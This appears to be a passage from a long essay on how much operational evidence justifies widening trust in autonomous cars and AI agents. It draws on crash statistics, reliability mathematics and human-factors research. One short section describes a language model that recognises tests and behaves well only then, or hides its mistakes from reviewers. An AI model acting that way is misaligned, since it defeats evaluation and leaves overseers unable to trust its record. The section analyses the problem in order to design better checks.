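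On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving and relied instead on the operator, who was looking at her phone.

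Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one some months earlier. This was also a step towards autonomy, although no permit recorded it. The safety board criticized Uber for doing too little to keep operators attentive, and Arizona for weak oversight of the tests.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the collision, and Uber stopped its tests everywhere. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, it put two employees in each car and limited the cars' speed. Pulling back was relatively easy because Uber had only a test fleet and owned the cars. Uber agreed to sell the self-driving division two years later.

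Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had reached a much later stage. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Days later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to the Department of Motor Vehicles' request to halve its fleet during the department's investigation.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, but its software mistook the impact for a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Unlike a Level 3 system, a Level 4 system is meant to reach a safe place without human help, and in this case the attempt made her injuries worse.

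The department suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver, which put it back at the first stage. The department said that Cruise had not initially shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this at the time, but in 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. It never returned to driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi business in December 2024.

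California could therefore suspend permits as well as grant them, but the suspension came 22 days after the collision and depended on facts that the company controlled. Crash statistics could not have replaced those facts, because companies have to report crashes to the federal government but, as IIHS points out, not how far their cars have driven. Its researchers counted 50 Cruise crashes between 2021 and 2024 that were serious enough to report to the police, but without the mileage they could not say whether Cruise's cars crashed more or less often than human drivers.

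Systems in privately owned cars are harder to withdraw. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because the controls on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to prevent misuse. Owners kept the system and received a software update that added warnings and checks.

### Waymo's crash data

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, together with a list of its crashes. Through June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over 271.3 million miles, that comes to roughly 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Waymo counts every crash in which its car hit something or was hit, regardless of fault.

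Raw crash counts are misleading because companies report many minor events that human drivers would ignore. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile per hour. Waymo focuses on crashes that cause injuries or set off an airbag, which are easier to compare.

People also fail to report some injury crashes. The federal road safety agency estimates that 32% never reach police records, so Waymo divides the recorded human rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this adjustment, Waymo would have found about 74% fewer injury crashes for its cars than for human drivers. The adjustment is uncertain because it is a national estimate and reporting habits differ between cities. But Waymo applies no such correction to crashes in which an airbag deployed, and it also finds 82% fewer of those.

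Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. The average crash in police records involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles per mile with crashes per mile for all traffic would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles in both rates.

Its benchmark covers passenger cars on the kinds of streets where it operates, excluding freeways. The benchmark also gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. The adjustment cannot account for time of day, because suitable data on human driving do not exist. None of the cities has much snow.

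The choice of benchmark strongly affects the results for individual cities. Waymo's injury-crash rate varies only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. San Francisco therefore shows the biggest improvement over human drivers, although Waymo's cars had more injury crashes per mile there than in Phoenix.

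### An independent check

Waymo estimates how many crashes people leave out of police records. For its comparison, IIHS, which insurers fund, instead removed automated vehicles' crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*).

The researchers collected the reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies had sent to the government from 2021 to 2024. After deleting hundreds of duplicates, they excluded about a quarter of the remaining incidents because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had happened. They read the descriptions of the 736 crashes left and judged whether an ordinary driver would have called the police for each one. They counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but usually not if a person complained of pain but left the scene.

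Only 22% of the crashes met this standard, including 89 that involved Waymo cars. In 64 of those, the car had no human driver. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in the same period, so they had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports a rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

The result depends on the researchers' judgment about which crashes to count, but only a large error would reverse it. If twice as many driverless Waymo crashes should have been counted, the rate would still have been 37% below the human one. Unreported crashes also probably bias the comparison against Waymo, because many human drivers do not report crashes that a reasonable person would, and about half of all crashes are never reported to the police.

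Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The cars therefore probably don't achieve their low rate by braking so abruptly that the drivers behind hit them.

The two sets of results agree in some cities and differ widely in others.

| Area | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 |
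|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | Not studied | 87% fewer |
| All areas | 68% fewer | 82% fewer |

Much of the overall difference between the IIHS and Waymo figures comes from the kinds of crash they count. When IIHS looked only at injury crashes, it found 81% fewer, almost the same as Waymo's figure, although the two handle unreported crashes differently. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting to the police could also explain the weak result in San Francisco. If the city's police record few minor crashes between human drivers, the human crash rate will look too low.

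Austin had the least data, because Waymo started there only in 2024. IIHS's result is too uncertain to show whether Waymo had an advantage in that city. Since then Waymo has driven 21 million miles in Austin, with about 11 injury crashes, compared with 68 expected from human drivers. IIHS has not yet checked these later figures.

### What a low crash rate leaves out

Koopman accepts that Waymo's numbers are encouraging but has long argued that they do not settle whether its cars are safe enough. One of his objections is that even 271 million miles are too few to establish a much lower death rate, because American drivers cover roughly 80 million miles for each person killed. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes. It points instead to its simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash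 when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo designed these simulations itself, so they are weaker evidence than miles on the road. The road data are stronger for serious injuries and deaths together, with about three crashes where 58 were expected.

Koopman also objects to using the average human driver as a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or speeding, and those who drive old cars without modern safety equipment. A careful, sober driver in a new car would be a tougher comparison. Waymo replies that the average shows how its cars change safety on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. In a study of 25 million miles with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models. Old cars are therefore unlikely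 to explain the advantage, but both comparison groups still include drunk drivers.

His broadest criticism is that a good average does not excuse negligent driving in a particular case. Courts do not acquit drivers of running a red light because they have excellent records. In late 2025 the Austin school district complained that Waymo cars had repeatedly passed school buses while children were getting on or off. Nobody was hurt, so the injury statistics did not include the incidents, but Waymo recalled its software to correct the behavior. Crash statistics also leave out cases in which a self-driving taxi blocks an ambulance without touching it. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete.

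Waymo decides what is safe enough before each software release, using tests, simulations and a formal argument called a safety case. It says its crash comparison was never meant to set that standard, and the crash data instead show afterwards whether its decisions were sound. This is close to the ideal of staged deployment, except that Waymo, which wants to expand, also sets the criteria for expansion.

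The record also pools many versions of the software. Waymo combines them because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes for reliable comparisons, and it notes that recent miles dominate the total. A new version could still perform worse than average for some time before the figures showed it. The same applies to new vehicles and new roads. Waymo (2026) announced in October that a new version of its Ojai vehicle would soon carry passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Las Vegas. The comparison does not yet include freeway driving, where crashes happen at higher speeds, because Waymo has too few freeway miles.

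IIHS doubts that outsiders can keep tracking driverless-car crashes under the present reporting system. Its researchers had to read the crash descriptions one by one, which Teoh and colleagues call unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS wants better national data on both crashes and mileage. Until other companies also publish their mileage, outsiders cannot calculate how often those companies' driverless cars crash, and they cannot assume that Waymo's record applies to them.

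## Statistics: how much experience justifies how much trust

Even if a company publishes every mile and every crash, someone has to decide how long a clean record must be to justify giving the system more freedom. A simple statistical rule covers the case when nothing has gone wrong yet. It applies to AI agents as well as cars, and it usually requires more experience than people expect.

### The rule of three

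Let p be the unknown chance that a system fails on any one trial. If trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject every value of p that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

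p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 runs without a failure, an AI agent's failure rate is below about 1 in 100 with 95% confidence. After 3,000, it is below about 1 in 1,000. The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 100 would complete 300 runs without a failure only about one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular agent is safe.

A report of zero failures is therefore hard to interpret without the number of trials. If the OpenAI test on which GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its authorized scope had 100 independent trials, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate of 3%. With 10,000 trials, it would be compatible only with rates up to 0.03%.

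One failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, because the calculation must then include the chance of exactly one failure as well as the chance of none.

| Failures | Bound on the failure rate | Runs needed to support 1 in 100 | Runs needed to support 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 474 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8 ÷ n | 775 | 7,750 |
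| 10 | 17.0 ÷ n | 1,700 | 17,000 |

A team has to choose the number of runs in advance. If it plans 300 runs, sees one failure and extends the test to 474, an agent that fails once in 100 runs has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%. A good agent can also fail the test. One that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300.

### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016), applied the same formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

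The 275 million miles are a minimum. To estimate a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles and have about 96 deaths. Safer cars would have to drive even further, because there would be fewer deaths to count. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for basing such estimates on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. With no deaths, the normal formula would give a rate of zero with no uncertainty. The 275 million mile figure does not depend on that formula.

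By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven just under 275 million miles, and at that spring's pace they would have passed that target about a week later. The target applies only if none of the crashes was fatal. If one of Waymo's roughly three crashes involving a serious injury or a death was fatal, the distance needed rises to 435 million miles, or to 711 million if all three were.

The human benchmark is also a poor match for Waymo's driving, because it covers all American roads and all vehicles, including motorcycles, which have about 20 times the average death rate per mile. Waymo's figures cover only city streets. The French technology site Clubic notes that the cars also often drive empty between rides, with no passengers who could die. The right benchmark for Waymo's driving could be higher or lower than 1.09, which would change the distance needed.

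If Waymo's cars drove 275 million miles without a death, that would show only that they are no deadlier than the average driver. Showing that they are 80% safer would take almost 1.4 billion miles without a death. A fleet that was 80% safer would still have a 45% chance of at least one death in the first 275 million miles.

### What earlier evidence is worth

Developers know something about a system before its first public trip from simulations, code inspections and closed-track tests. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the record of later trips. It starts from a prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and then shifts probability towards the rates that best explain the record. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that a complete prior often adds assumptions that nobody can justify.

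Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and colleagues avoid this problem with conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only what the evidence can support, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a certain value. Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the method to self-driving cars.

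Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, give an example in which the assessor is 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than the target of about one death per 100 million miles. The most pessimistic prior puts the other 10% just above the target, where an unsafe car is hardest to tell from a safe one. The odds that the car is safe are then 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. A safe car will almost certainly drive n miles without a death, while an unsafe one does so with probability e^(−pn). A clean record therefore multiplies the odds by about e^(pn):

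9 × e^(pn) = 19, so n = ln(19 ÷ 9) ÷ p ≈ 69 million miles

The earlier evidence cuts the distance by three quarters. With prior confidence of only 50%, the odds start at 1 to 1 and the distance is again about 270 million miles.

The method is conservative about everything except the assessor's own statement. Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket, even though both had gone through expensive development and checking.

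### A schedule for widening exposure

Regulators can also ask for less than a lifetime guarantee. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains how this could work for aircraft. The Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights, but an aircraft type might make only about a thousand test flights before certification. A thousand flights are too few to support confidence in millions more, but they may be enough for the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. Experience from those six months can then help justify the next six with a larger fleet.

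Bishop and colleagues turn this idea into a formula for the chance of getting through a further period without a mishap, given a clean record so far. In the simplest version, the assessor supplies only the probability that the system has no dangerous fault. The worst case is a fault that shows up rarely enough to have stayed hidden until now but often enough to cause a mishap in the next period. The table shows the prior confidence needed for different lengths of further operation.

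| Further operation, as a multiple of past operation | For 90% confidence of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

A short extension beyond the existing record needs only moderate prior confidence, but someone who wants to go a hundred times beyond it must already be almost as confident as they hope to be afterwards.

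Bishop and colleagues work through a test program for cars in which the developer has 80% prior confidence and accepts a 10% risk of a mishap at each step. According to the table, the developer can then operate the cars three times as much as it already has.

| Month | Test cars | Total car-months without a mishap | Further car-months allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
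| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the fleet stays at nine cars, the last allowance covers another 4.3 months. A developer who went from one car to a hundred in the second month would need prior confidence of 89%. There is no road record before the first month, so the risk in that month depends entirely on the prior and could be as high as 20%.

Nobody can be 80% sure that a complex car has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues instead assume 80% confidence that the car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometers, and treat that rate as zero for a short time. If each car drives 10,000 kilometers a month, this approximation is reasonable for the first 100 car-months, because at that rate the chance of an accident over those 1 million kilometers is at most 1%.

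A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate and the evidence supports further operation of five times the past total, the allowance lasts about 1.45 times as long as the fleet has already been in service. For a fleet that has run for five years, that is another 7.2 years. If the company opens a second identical factory at the five-year mark, the allowance lasts only 5.8 years. Waymo's mileage is growing fast in absolute terms but more modestly relative to its record. It added 50 million miles in the spring of 2026, less than a quarter of its earlier total.

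The same formula can also work for an AI agent. With 82% prior confidence that the agent has no fault of a certain dangerous kind, and a 5% risk at each stage, each stage can be as long as all the earlier ones together. After 300 clean supervised runs, the agent could do 300 alone, then 600, then 1,200. The rule of three by itself would not justify even the first of these stages, because it still allows a failure rate of 1%, which would mean about three failures in the next 300 runs. It is hard to see how anyone could justify the 82% for a language model's behavior in general. That confidence is more plausible for one narrow kind of harm that a simple, well-tested check can block, such as a payment above a fixed limit. Bishop and colleagues likewise expect high prior confidence mainly in simple safety monitors for vehicles in controlled places such as factories.

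A single mishap ends the schedule, because it proves the system has a fault. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable in early operation, when a serious accident would be strong evidence that the car is much worse than its developer claimed. Later, even an acceptable fleet will have some accidents, and they say their method cannot yet handle that stage.

### Failures that come in clusters

All these calculations assume that trials are independent. If an evaluator gives an agent 30 tasks ten times each, and the agent always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the 300 runs contain only 30 independent results. A record with no failures then supports a failure rate below 10%, not 1%. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of the risks that AI agents create as they work, accounts for this in its margins of error by resampling its 76 source tasks as whole groups instead of treating every run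 as separate evidence.

Failures can also follow one another, as when an agent misreads an instruction and repeats the mistake all afternoon. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, add a second unknown to the calculation, the chance that one failure is immediately followed by another. Correlated failures are a greater problem for software than for human workers, because thousands of copies may share the same fault. A new kind of road sign or a cleverly worded email could make them all fail on the same day, even if the average failure rate over several years is low.

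### Rare and severe harms

The failure rate an organization can accept depends on what a failure costs. If an agent's mistake costs $10, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means an average loss of one cent per run, and by the rule of three, 3,000 clean runs are enough to support that rate. If the mistake costs $10 million, keeping the average loss at one cent requires a rate of 1 in a billion, which takes three billion clean runs to support.

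Civil aviation has had this problem for decades. American and European rules limit catastrophic failures to about one per billion flight hours, a rate no manufacturer could demonstrate before certification. Bishop and colleagues explain that Western regulators therefore ask manufacturers to show that they followed strict development practices, rather than to prove statistically that software meets the limit. Britain's nuclear regulator requires both good development and independent evidence, including statistical tests, but usually for systems that are only one of several layers of protection.

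A failure count can also obscure how many of the failures were serious. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) give the example of a monitor that decides whether a car should brake. It makes four errors in 50,000 decisions, of which two are false alarms and two are missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not distinguish this monitor from one whose four errors were all missed dangers. They find that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

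### New places and new versions

A system's failure-free record applies to the conditions in which the system operated. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much of that record carries over when a car with unchanged software goes from winter to summer driving. Their assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because hazardous situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. Even so, 1,000 winter situations without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer situations, adding the winter record raises confidence from 84% to 90% that the car fails less than once in 1,000 situations. A longer winter record adds almost nothing.

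The numbers are only an illustration, but the case is a favorable one. Companies usually expand from easy conditions to harder ones, as Waymo did when it went from the Phoenix suburbs to San Francisco. An assessor then has much less reason to believe the new conditions are no worse than the old ones.

Changes to the system itself are harder to assess. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that tests support a reliability claim only if they use the same version of the software. Applied strictly, this rule would reset Waymo's record to zero with every update. Engineers have long used the records of older machines to assess new ones, but *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) notes that this is more difficult with software. Bishop and colleagues accept the old record if the developer can show convincingly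 that the change has not made the system less safe. They add that an attempted repair to a machine-learning system may not make it safer.

A short calculation shows how much depends on that comparison. An assessor might be 95% sure that the old version fails less than once in 1,000 runs, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The probability that both beliefs are true is at least:

0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.85

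The assessor can therefore be at least 85% sure that the new version also fails less than once in 1,000 runs. If confidence in the comparison is only 50%, the guaranteed confidence in the new version drops to 45%. More runs of the old version can raise the 0.95 to at most 1, so the guaranteed confidence in the new version cannot exceed confidence in the comparison.

A large capability gain makes it hard to justify trusting a new agent on the basis of its predecessor's record. An agent that cannot find software vulnerabilities will never break into a server, however many runs it completes, so its clean record is no evidence about a successor that can. People also give a stronger agent longer tasks and more tools, so its operating domain changes with the upgrade. If an organization expanded an agent's permissions in careful stages over two years and then installed a far more capable model with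 the same permissions, the new model would start at the final stage without having completed any runs.

Small updates also weaken the record. If each of ten updates independently has a 99% chance of leaving the system no worse, the chance that all ten do is about 90%. But if small updates are infrequent enough, each version can build up its own record before the next one arrives. If an agent does 1,000 runs a month and gets a new model every month, the current version's record can never support a claim of a failure rate below about 1 in 330.

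Developers often release an update to a small part of a fleet first. This catches frequent faults but misses rare ones. Waymo has more than 4,000 cars, each driving roughly 1,000 miles a week. If it tried an update on 40 of them for a week, they would cover about 40,000 miles. An update that made the cars as dangerous as human drivers would multiply their rate of injury crashes more than fivefold, but the trial would still have about an 86% chance of ending without an injury crash.

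### Systems that recognize a test

A test result applies to real use only if the system behaves the same way in testing and in use. A language model, unlike a car's brakes, may detect that a task looks artificial. If it behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, even a million test runs without a failure put no upper limit on its failure rate in real use.

Checking a random sample of real work solves part of the problem, as long as the system cannot tell which runs the reviewers will check. The reviewers also have to notice the failures. If they catch a share d of them, the bound becomes:

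p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × d)

With 300 clean checks and reviewers who catch half of all failures, the bound is 2% instead of 1%. If a more capable system hides its mistakes better, d (the share of failures that reviewers catch) falls, and the same number of clean checks is weaker evidence than it was for the previous version. An organization can estimate d by planting known failures among the runs, but these may be easier to find than the ones a system hides.

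### The cost of waiting

Demanding more evidence has a downside when the existing alternative is dangerous. Nidhi Kalra, who helped calculate the 275 million miles, later wrote RAND's *The Enemy of Good: Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* with David Groves. They modeled 500 scenarios for introducing self-driving cars. They compared allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

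Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that, in a model, introducing self-driving cars sooner saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all conditions and over 30 years in all of them. The difference over 30 years could reach hundreds of thousands of lives. The early policy does better because people go on dying in ordinary crashes while regulators wait, and because self-driving cars improve faster once they are on the road. The model assumes the second reason, which would not hold if repairs did not reliably make the cars safer.

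Regulators would also have to know when the cars are 10% safer. Demonstrating a 10% lower death rate by Kalra and Paddock's method requires about 22 billion miles of driving, which would take Waymo more than a century at its spring 2026 pace. A regulator who follows the early policy therefore has to approve cars before their fatality record can prove that they are safer than people.

Limiting exposure makes that gamble more acceptable. If self-driving cars were twice as deadly as human drivers, they would cause about one death over 50 million miles, twice as many as people would have caused. If they drove all of the roughly three trillion miles that Americans cover each year, they would cause more than 30,000 additional deaths. A gradual rollout can start saving lives early if the cars are safer than human drivers, and it gives regulators a chance to stop before the losses become large if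 they are not.

This argument works for cars because human driving does known harm every day and each crash is limited in size. It also applies to some uses of AI, such as a system that checks prescriptions in a hospital where tired doctors already make mistakes. It is much weaker for an agent whose first serious failure could shut down a power grid, since a small trial would not limit the damage.

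## Experiments and field studies: does human trust follow reliability?

A regulator can use statistics to judge how much trust a system's record supports. But the person using the system rarely knows that record and has to decide from minute to minute how closely to watch. Psychologists have studied such decisions for decades, mostly with pilots, drivers and factory operators. In their experiments, people trust reliable machines more than unreliable ones, but their trust adjusts slowly, and their attention fades when a machine seldom fails.

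### Trust, reliance and what a user can see

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the field, separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior, because people do not always act on their trust. A pilot may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on. Operators who doubt their own skill are also more inclined to leave a machine in control. In one study, errors by a navigation aid reduced drivers' reliance on it more in a city they knew than in an unfamiliar one. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) notes that people can misjudge how well they would do by hand as well as how well the machine would do.

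In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call over-reliance on a machine "misuse" and failure to use a helpful one "disuse". Lee and See give examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

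To avoid both mistakes, a user needs to know how well the system has performed, how it works and what its designers built it to do. Performance is often hard to observe. Someone who switches off an automatic pump controller, for example, cannot see whether it has improved. Two operators who start with slightly different levels of trust can therefore end up with very different levels, because the one who uses the controller sees it work and trusts it more, while the one who runs the pump by hand learns nothing new about it.

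Even someone who uses a system constantly sees much less evidence of its reliability than the developer does. Suppose a driver-assistance system makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles on average. About 30% of people who drive 12,000 miles a year with it will see no dangerous mistakes that year, because e^(−1.2) ≈ 0.30. The system may seem to them never to fail, but by the rule of three, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that it makes fewer than one mistake per 4,000 miles. A manufacturer with 100,000 of these cars on the road could find about 120,000 mistakes in its records for the same year. Users can calibrate their trust to rare failures only if someone with access to the larger record tells them what it contains.

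Such information affects behavior even when it is false. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms. Gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this effect.

### How trust responds to errors

Several of the experiments that Lee and See review used a simulated pasteurization plant, in which people could run a pump themselves or leave it to an automatic controller. When the controller developed a fault, their trust did not drop to its new level at once. It fell quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly along an exponential curve:

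remaining gap = initial gap × e^(−n/τ)

The gap is the difference between a person's current trust and the level that matches the system's new reliability. Here n is the number of uses since the change, and τ sets how slowly trust adjusts. If τ is 20, 37% of the gap remains after 20 uses and 5% after 60. A model of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much the operators relied on automation.

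A time lag matters more when the system keeps changing. With the same τ, someone who gives an AI agent ten tasks a month would need about six months to adjust almost fully to a new version. If the developer replaces the model every two months, that person's trust will always partly reflect earlier versions.

Unlike the formula, people give bad surprises more weight than good ones. Lee and See find that a system's worst behavior influences trust most, and that trust may not recover fully when reliability improves. A system that starts out unreliable gets less trust and less use even after it improves, while trust holds up better if a system starts well and then deteriorates. A company that releases an agent too early may therefore put people off a later version that deserves their trust. An agent that starts well and then gets worse is more dangerous, because users may keep relying on it.

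Researchers can miss a loss of trust if they ask about it only at the end. In *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust* (2013), Desai and colleagues repeatedly asked people how much they trusted a robot while they worked with it. The robot's reliability dropped at different moments. Early drops reduced trust during the run, but much of that loss did not show up in a questionnaire afterwards.

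Trust also does not fall in proportion to reliability. Some experiments found a level of reliability below which trust collapses, but estimates of that level range from 60% to 90%, depending on the task. Predictability can matter as much as the size of the error. In the plant simulations, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one, because operators could learn to compensate for the constant fault. People will even rely on a machine they know to be faulty if they understand the fault. Users cannot easily learn when to step in with a language model, because it may solve a hard problem and then fail at an easier one.

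### Why people stop watching

The best-known experiment on attention is *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh. In a simplified flight simulation, 24 participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The system sometimes missed a malfunction, which the participants were supposed to notice and correct themselves.

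The automatic system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. People have little reason to keep checking a system that behaves consistently, and the constant group caught only about 33% of the malfunctions the system missed, compared with about 82% in the variable group.

According to Lee and See, people whose only task was to monitor a system caught almost all of its failures, so having other work to do causes much of the problem. Later experiments found the same lapses in experienced pilots, and also when failures were rare. Personality predicted poorly who would miss failures. In one experiment where the system's reliability stayed constant, people whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency detected 53% of failures, compared with 19% for the others.

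Lee and See report Moray's argument that a person with several duties should check a reliable machine only occasionally, and will then miss some failures even with a sensible strategy. On this view, better training cannot remove the problem, because the job requires more attention than one person has.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they consider the machine better at it than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. But people can hardly maintain effective attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Their manual skills also decline without practice, although they have to take over in the unusual situations that call for the most skill. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator, may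 require the greatest investment in training operators.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested part of this argument in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. More automation improved performance and reduced workload as long as the system worked. When it failed, people who had been using more automation performed worse and knew less about the situation. These harms were most likely once the system went beyond helping people analyze information and began choosing what to do.

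Most of the experiments used simplified tasks, however. Jamieson and Skraaning found no such trade-off when they tested professional operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Professionals who know the whole plant may keep track of it without controlling it themselves. The meta-analysis is therefore a better guide to ordinary users of a new system than to highly trained crews.

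### Taking back the wheel

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume control on a highway when there was no emergency. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds, or about 6 seconds while reading. Some took more than 20 seconds, over twice the time Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system allowed. People respond faster in an emergency, but a system designed only for the average driver will give the slowest drivers too little time.

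Drivers can also have both hands on the wheel before they are driving well. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator could take around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation handed over control.

These studies observed people for about an hour. *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021), a study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, followed 20 volunteers for a month. Some of them drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that keeps the car in its lane. By the end of the month, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, as they had been at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove without assistance. The sample was small,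 but the change fits what Google saw on its in-car cameras.

Watching the road may not be enough to prevent a crash either. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable assistance system on a test track for about half an hour. Then a stationary car or a large bag appeared ahead, and the system did not react. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders kept most drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they had come to expect the car to avoid it.

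### Good, but not good enough

Very unreliable systems are often not worth supervising. *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) compared studies of systems that warn or diagnose, and found that people performed worse with a system less than about 70% reliable than with none. But users of very unreliable systems at least know that they have to check them.

Supervision gets harder as a system improves, because the number of mistakes that get through depends on both the system and its supervisor:

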